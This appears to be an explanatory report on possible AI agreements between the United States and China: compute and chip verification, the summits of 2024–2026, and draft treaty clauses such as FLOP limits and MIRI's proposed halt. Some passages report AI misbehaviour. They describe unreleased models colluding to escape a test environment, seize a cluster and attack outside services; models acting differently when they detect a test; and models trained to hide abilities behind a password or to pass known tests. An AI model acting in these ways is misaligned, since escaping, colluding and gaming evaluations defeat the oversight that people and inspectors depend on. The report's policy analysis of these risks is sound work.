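# AI agreements between rival states: what they can contain and what makes them hold

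## What an AI agreement between rivals would govern

In an AI agreement between rival states, governments that distrust each other make commitments about how they will build, use or share advanced AI. The agreement can be a treaty with inspectors or a one-page joint statement. The main case is the United States and China, which are far ahead of every other country in AI. In 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel (a line for telling the other government about a dangerous AI event), but they did not agree on any binding limits.

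Most arms control has dealt with physical things such as missiles, warheads and test explosions. AI involves both physical things and information, and whether anyone can check a promise about it depends largely on which of the two the promise covers.

### How companies make and run a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with a user's request to produce an answer. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). In training, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to improve the output. Running the finished model is called inference.

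Both require compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, mostly in data centres. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A hundred thousand of these chips, running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. A limit on the size of a run is therefore a limit on chips multiplied by time, so counting a state's chips is not enough to establish whether it has kept to the limit.

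Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites expert estimates that training a leading model could take millions of chips by 2030. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, roughly a millionfold increase. Few companies can afford that much compute, and those that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

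### What leaves traces and what anyone can copy

Large data centres are hard to hide. American ones now approach a gigawatt of power and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, as Chan told a US House committee in April 2026. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling plant that such a site needs. Satellites and signals intelligence are among a state's national technical means, its own tools for watching another state. Private groups also try to monitor data centres. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

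It is much harder to learn from a distance what the chips inside are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a state's own tools are of limited use for this, and that detailed checks need the cooperation of the country being inspected.

Weights, data and algorithms leave hardly any trace. At one byte per number, Kimi K3's weights come to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Whoever copies them has the model, and a thief can do so while leaving the original in place. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone with a copy still needs chips to run it. As a result, American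 hardware and cloud services have become a platform on which Chinese models spread, as Bresnick describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026).

For these reasons, most proposals regulate AI through its chips. A promise about a model's abilities would be harder to check, since even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own models, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Limits on compute have weaknesses too. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centres, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of compute. Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen and still expect rules on data-centre computation to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, though they judged them unverifiable in 2025. The experts whom the UN board consulted disagreed about whether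 checks could be built into the chips themselves, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Who holds what in late 2026

American companies have produced every frontier model since 2023 on Epoch AI's capability index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures make the gap look very small. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes it as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. But a lead of a few per cent can amount to a few months. In the comparison in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best Chinese open-weight model on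 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, about 8% below the 368 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An American model had first reached 337 some 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier. These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

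The gap also varies by skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a joint British and American government test from July, which included turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) writes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did far better. In December AISI found it comparable to an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

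The American advantage in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, Chan testified, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI firms, planned $53 billion over three years. China is better placed in research talent. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that startled the industry in early 2025, had never left the country to study or work, according to an analysis that Time cites.

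The supply of chips depends on a few firms. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make much of the fast memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. US export controls restrict sales of those machines to China, so Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, depends on a domestic manufacturer whose best process fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's.

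China also has some leverage over the chip supply chain. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from there.

These totals are all uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If two governments opened talks by declaring their stocks, each would have reason to doubt the other's figure. The balance will also change. In the scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology controls, the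 American lead in compute in 2030 ranges from threefold to seventeenfold, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how fast Chinese production grows.

### What makes two states rivals, and what an agreement between them needs

Friendly states accept inspections too, as Japan and Germany do from international nuclear inspectors. Between rivals, however, neither government treats the other's word as evidence, and each spies on the other and expects the same in return. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends both that US agencies gather more intelligence on foreign AI development and that American companies better protect their model weights from theft. No court can compel either side. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement of a judgment by the UN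 Security Council.

Such rivals have still managed to agree. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control, but warns that cooperation between rivals also carries risks.

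Two rival states might promise each other not to allow training runs above a certain size. The incentive is whatever makes each state better off keeping that promise than secretly breaking it. The exchange is what each gives for the other's consent, and the contributions can differ, with one side offering chips and the other access for inspectors. Verification is how each state judges whether the other is keeping the agreement. It may rely on national technical means or on a declared data centre, a site that a state has reported and opened to agreed checks. Those checks may include workload verification, which establishes what computation a set of chips performed without revealing all its content. The response to a breach has to be quick enough to deter breakout, which means leaving or breaking the agreement to gain an advantage before the other side can react. Domestic authority is a government's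 power to hold its own companies, and later governments, to what it signed. All of these parts depend on information that often only the AI developers have.

In cooperative verification, a state that Harack and colleagues call the Prover demonstrates its compliance, and another, the Verifier, weighs the evidence. When a limit applies to both states, each has both roles.

### AI as the thing restrained and as the inspector's tool

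The agreement in the example above restrains AI. Harack and colleagues class this as regulation, one of five families of agreement they distinguish. The other four are sharing knowledge, for instance about AI risks; transferring resources such as chips; pooling resources in a joint project; and preparing together for emergencies. Harack and colleagues judged that pooling was already verifiable in 2025, because members of a joint institution can see where the resources go. They rated detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons the least verifiable, and expected five years of work to improve this only a little.

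AI can also do some of the checking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors direct AI agents to read large amounts of company data and flag possible violations for further review. Human inspectors could read only a tiny part of that data. The agents might belong to the company under inspection or come from a trusted outside source. The company's own agents are harder to trust because they come from the party with something to hide. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the International AI Safety Report, as covered in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A verifier therefore has to check that an AI tool is reliable before depending on it.

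### Why governments consider agreements at all

One reason for an agreement is that developers may lose control of what they build. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP cites the episode in its case for preparing early. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping). Their main worry was that AI would automate AI research and outrun human oversight. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, argued that the scarcest resource for controlling AI is time, rather than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could create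 more of it. IFP is more guarded. It finds the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence, and says a slowdown could also delay cures and reduce growth.

The two governments more obviously share an interest in preventing misuse by third parties. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made tools to people with little skill, according to the safety report that AAP summarises. A criminal with a downloaded model can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. The governments' interests differ on limiting the release of model weights, because the best freely available models are Chinese and a limit would mainly affect Chinese firms.

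Another danger is unintended war. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the risks of the current competition include faster integration of AI into military systems and instability that could bring major powers into direct confrontation. A government that cannot see how far its rival has advanced may assume the worst and act on it. Reliable information would help reduce this danger even if neither side limited what it builds.

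The race itself is the hardest of these reasons to act on. Essayists in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argue that the race is misguided, but they also explain that a government would hesitate to leave it because the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. Even officials who would gladly slow down together therefore see slowing down alone as reckless. Rhodium Group attributes a version of this reasoning to Anthropic and to American advocates of tight export controls. They reason that if AI that builds its own successors is as dangerous as they believe, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows in parallel, and they conclude that Washington should cut off more of China's chip supply. The same premise would support a treaty just as well, and the choice between them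 depends largely on whether the United States can slow China down without China's consent.

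## What the United States, China and other states have agreed so far

The agreements between the United States and China on AI consist of a handful of statements. Most are only a sentence or two long, and the two governments have usually published them separately.

Minutes and public statements can still be legally binding, because wording and intention count for more than form. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement, because they set out commitments as well as summarising a discussion. In 1974 it ruled that France was bound by public announcements from its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In both cases a government had committed to do something definite. A rougher test, for politics as well as law, is whether anyone could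 show that a government had broken its word.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on which agencies in each country could run such talks. The meeting produced no joint text, and no second round followed.

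MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, so a meeting about military uses of AI drifted into politics and trade. The governments' summaries from the time are consistent with this, reporting that Washington raised China's misuse of AI and Beijing complained about American technology restrictions.

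Asia Society says the channel did not survive the change of US administration mainly because the participants on both sides were generalists from diplomatic and security offices, with neither the means to evaluate advanced models nor authority over them. The two accounts differ on how technical the American team was. A new president might well have interrupted even a well-staffed channel, but an agency whose regular work depended on the talks would have had a reason to revive them.

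In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement. It covers only that decision and leaves out the early-warning and targeting software that shapes what a president knows when making it.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. The United States had already adopted the policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons use in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In their view, the two sides negotiated when and how to announce the policy, and each would have followed it anyway. The statement is therefore easy to keep, but neither side gave up much for it. Only an insider could show that a government had broken it. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete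 understanding on AI between the two countries.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences, but none was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks after the announcement.

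The two governments described the result differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of setting up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". Such a protocol might require each country to make its developers secure their model weights or screen their customers, whereas a dialogue requires only that officials meet. Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Asia Society found no matching statement from Washington.

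The first session took four months to arrange. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would come before Xi's visit to Washington. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. At the talks, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence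 dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

This arrangement fixes one of the problems of the Geneva talks, because Bessent and He are both senior enough to speak for their governments. But neither runs an agency that tests models. CAISI, the American body with the most experience of testing, is a centre within the Commerce Department that has no regulatory powers and relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. According to Asia Society, China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. And because the dialogue sits under the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

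### Washington, September 2026: one understanding in two versions

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes its passage on AI. The next day China published its own list of eight items, with AI seventh. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full list.

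Each government described the dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences. The governments' versions match almost phrase for phrase, which suggests that officials had negotiated a common text.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
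| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The dates differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits Beijing's view that the New York talks were the first.

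The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's English text uses "AI" throughout, and so does its English account of the leaders' November meeting. The difference has little practical importance, because the Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general. But outsiders can rarely compare one government's report of an agreement with the other's behaviour, and here the two do not match. Perhaps Xi accepted the term only for American documents. Either way, one side's claim about what both agreed is weak evidence until the other side repeats it.

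The common text also commits the two governments to little. The scope is to "exchange views", so a government could ignore every view it heard without breaking it. Neither text names an office to run the channel, sets a date for opening it or defines an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what each side would have to report to the other. The only visible ways to break the understanding would be to refuse to meet or never to open the channel.

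The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That passage does not mention AI, though a crisis line could presumably carry a warning about a military AI accident. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair argument for modest texts, provided that officials go on to use them.

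### What the two leaders say they want

Trump has been openly hostile to limits on AI. During the summit he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he had earlier dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected such calls and had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

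His officials take a slightly different position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. He had taken the same position in February, when he led the American delegation to an AI summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This position is compatible with dialogue and an incident channel, but not with an international inspectorate and probably not with a verified limit.

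Xi has sounded more willing. At the White House he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", and he proposed that they guard together against malicious use. He did not say what limits either would involve. "Human control" could mean a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, or only that every system has an off switch. His language leaves room for a binding agreement, but he did not offer one. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier development to be paced, Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused him of fearmongering to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

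### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes its passage on AI to Xi alone. It reports him saying that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against safety risks and ensure that AI remains under human control. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the two sides' name for their relationship as a whole. It quotes nothing from Trump on AI.

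American accounts went further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails but did not describe them. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the promise:

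- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These differ a great deal. The first would cover an air-defence system that fires on incoming missiles faster than a person can react. The last covers only the decision to launch a large operation, so a general who orders an attack and leaves the rest to machines would satisfy it. Most armed forces probably meet that standard already. Even a precise version would be hard to check, because outsiders can rarely see whether a person took part in a decision.

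Bessent spoke as though a text existed, using the words "it says that both sides agree". But the Reuters report names no document, and China's readout does not contain the promise. The Lima statement is better documented because both governments put it in writing, although the promise Bessent described would cover far more military activity.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. The Korea Times, carrying a story by the South Korean agency Yonhap, took the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting. On that reading, Trump and Xi held it on 19 November. The Associated Press had described a dialogue specifically on AI, scheduled for November. Neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions such a session, and the readout names no delegations. If a conversation between the presidents is enough to meet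 the commitment, it will do little to build the expert contacts that Geneva lacked. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Agreements with more parties

The great powers have rarely supported the same multilateral agreements on AI. An early exception was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but did not agree to any limits on the technology.

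The United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. At the follow-up in Seoul in 2024, the United States supported a more detailed document, but China did not. Neither country signed at the third conference, in A Coruña in February 2026. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. All these documents are voluntary.

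The UN General Assembly can recommend action on autonomous weapons but cannot impose it. Its first resolution on them, in December 2023, mainly asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. In 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing a later resolution, and China again abstained. Support from well over 100 other states cannot make up for this, because a ban would matter most for the countries with the most advanced weapons.

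In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which urged states to keep those systems under human control. The United States voted against it, as did Russia, and China did not vote in favour. The United States and China had affirmed much the same principle in Lima a year earlier. A government may accept a policy but still object to a UN text about it because of the forum, the wording or the prospect of further demands.

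The UN has made more headway with institutions that only study and discuss AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created, by consensus, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board. The Dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can prescribe policy. The United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could give rival governments a shared account of the risks, but it cannot inspect anything.

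The table sets out the main texts and reported understandings.

| Date | Parties | Promise | Written text | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | States at The Hague, including the US and China | Use military AI responsibly | Voluntary joint call | None |
| 2023 | US and more than 50 others, without China or Russia | Follow principles for military AI | Voluntary declaration | None |
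| November 2023 | US, China and others at Bletchley | Cooperate on understanding AI risks | Joint declaration | None |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly; US for, Russia against, China abstaining | Gather views on autonomous weapons | Resolution, not binding | Publication of the Secretary-General's report |
| May 2024 | US and China, in Geneva | None | Separate summaries only | None |
| November 2024 | US and China, in Lima | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Same statement in separate texts | None |
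| August 2025 | UN General Assembly, by consensus | Set up a scientific panel and a dialogue | Resolution | Visible from whether the bodies meet and report |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly; US and Russia against, China not in favour | Keep nuclear command systems that use AI under human control | Resolution, not binding | None |
| May 2026 | US and China, in Beijing | Begin a dialogue on AI | Chinese statement; spoken remarks by Bessent | Visible from whether officials meet |
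| September 2026 | US and China, in Washington | Exchange views by or in November; set up an incident channel | Nearly matching separate texts | Visible only if the governments disclose meetings and the channel's opening |
| November 2026 | US and China, in Shenzhen | Involve humans in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Spoken remarks by Bessent; absent from China's readout | None |

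## What an agreement could ask each side to do

So far, the United States and China have promised each other little more than to talk. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed much more, from comparing safety tests to stopping frontier AI development. Promises that require each side to give up more are not always harder to check.

### Acting in parallel and sharing information

The lightest proposal needs no pact. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two compare methods. A joint statement might read: *Each government will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities under its own rules, and will explain its methods to the other.*

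Americans have more experience testing whether a model can devise new pathogens or evade its operators, while China has spent four years making companies register and test their models. Some test methods also help developers build the ability being tested, so officials would have to weigh each exchange. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

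The two governments would have to define which abilities count as dangerous, but inspectors would have little to check beyond published rules. Sheehan argues that officials who meet regularly can still tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, and that without such contact each side will assume the worst. He opposes bargaining, and thinks the Americans should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls. His approach leaves out anything a government would do only if its rival did it too, such as slowing down. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

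A duty to inform goes further. A clause might read: *Each Party shall notify the other 30 days before starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP.* The parties would have to define a training run, decide who estimates its size and settle whether military runs count. An inspector could confirm that a declared run took place, but would need another source to discover an undeclared one. Harack and colleagues distinguish authentic information from complete information. A state can sometimes test authenticity by repeating the work, but establishing completeness requires evidence that the other side held nothing back, which may be impossible to get. Governments have a poor record of disclosure. The Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl meltdown, and states have often failed to report health emergencies as international rules require.

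The Center for American Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to commit to publishing research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and on keeping control of models. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American work to make their own models safer. The argument holds only for research that improves safety much more than capability.

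### Bans on conduct and tests before release

Governments could also rule out particular acts. As an early step towards a much stricter treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that the United States and China renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A clause could read: *Neither Party shall be the first to use AI in a cyberattack on the other's power grids, hospitals, banks or elections.*

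Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban covers an attack that a person carries out with AI-written code, and whether breaking into a power company's network just to look around counts as an attack. The victim would see the damage but might not be able to prove who caused it. Harack and colleagues add that states can stockpile cyberweapons in secret, and that a defender looking for flaws to fix and a criminal looking for flaws to exploit may send a model the same request. A ban like this gives governments a standard to appeal to after an attack, but little means of checking compliance beforehand.

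Shared safety tests would affect developers more directly: *No company in either country shall release a frontier model until it has passed the agreed tests.* The Center for American Progress notes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. Both countries could build on existing measures. China already requires tests, though its early rules focused on controlling online information. The United States has restricted some American releases and has a framework for frontier models, but as of September it kept the framework's text secret and exempted Chinese open-weight models.

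The hardest term to define may be "release", since a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. An inspector could examine a released model directly, but before release would have to trust that the developer had supplied the right model and had not trained it to hide an ability until someone entered a password. Developers who know the tests can train models to pass them, but if one government keeps its tests secret, the other cannot be sure what they measure.

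### Why drafters count chips and FLOP

A test of a finished model also comes too late to stop anyone from building it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they propose limiting the amount of computation. Arms control has precedents for this. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships. A limit expressed in FLOP leaves governments less room for dispute than a judgment about whether a model is "dangerous", and inspectors can count the chips that supply the computation.

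In Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft, each party agrees to "ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds". Developers can train with lower-precision numbers, which lets a chip do more operations per second, so the draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also counts later adjustments to a model as training, because a developer could otherwise do much of the work after the official run ended. An inspector could count the chips and measure their power use, but would need workload verification to distinguish training from inference.

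Harack and colleagues describe a choice between blunt and fine-grained limits. A blunt limit changes the hardware, for example by restricting how developers may connect their chips, so that large training runs become slow and expensive. Inspectors can check it without learning much about what the chips are doing, but it hampers lawful work and probably cannot stop large runs completely. A fine-grained limit could stop large runs and leave other work alone, but the inspectors' software would need to see much more of that work.

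### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, if a treaty fixed the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the limit could achieve after one year what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after three years what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year, which would bring it to 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the original, after a little over four years.

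Rules about chips become less effective in the same way. If inspectors start by monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, then after three years of threefold annual progress they would have to monitor clusters with less computing power than a single H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring those would be feasible or desirable.

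Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A limit on training also does not restrict methods that improve a finished model's answers by using more compute on inference.

A treaty could deal with this by lowering its limits regularly, by restricting the research that makes training more efficient, or by accepting that the limits will only delay new capabilities. Limits on chips would also slow that research somewhat, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

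### Limits on the speed of automated research

The 1,300 employees who called for pacing in July left the mechanism undefined. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommend that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them. A binding clause might read: *AI agents shall use no more than a tenth of any frontier developer's compute for AI research.*

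To limit automated AI research, negotiators would first have to define it. An agent that repairs a fault in a data centre, for example, also speeds up the research done there. An agent doing research runs on the same chips as one answering customers, so inspectors would need records of what people had asked each agent to do to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to establish that an existing model is not doing forbidden research. A limit on automated research would leave developers freer than a ban on large training runs, but require more intrusive inspection.

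The parties could instead let the limit on training compute rise on a schedule. Frontier training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms add a threefold gain, so effective compute grows roughly twelvefold a year. A limit that doubled annually would reduce that growth to sixfold. Inspectors could check it like any other FLOP limit. The limit would achieve less if AI sped up algorithmic research, because the threefold figure would then rise.

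### A halt, written out in full

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They think companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe, and that human extinction could follow. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft agreement of November 2025 sets out a halt in 15 articles, with commentary. They say its numbers are guesses that need further study.

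Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI can do this. The article therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the measurable limits replace the definition.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
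|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

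These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would use about 300 times the compute at which the ban starts. Monitoring would start at the amount of compute 16 H100s can supply in about a week. Those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would supervise universities and small companies as well as frontier developers.

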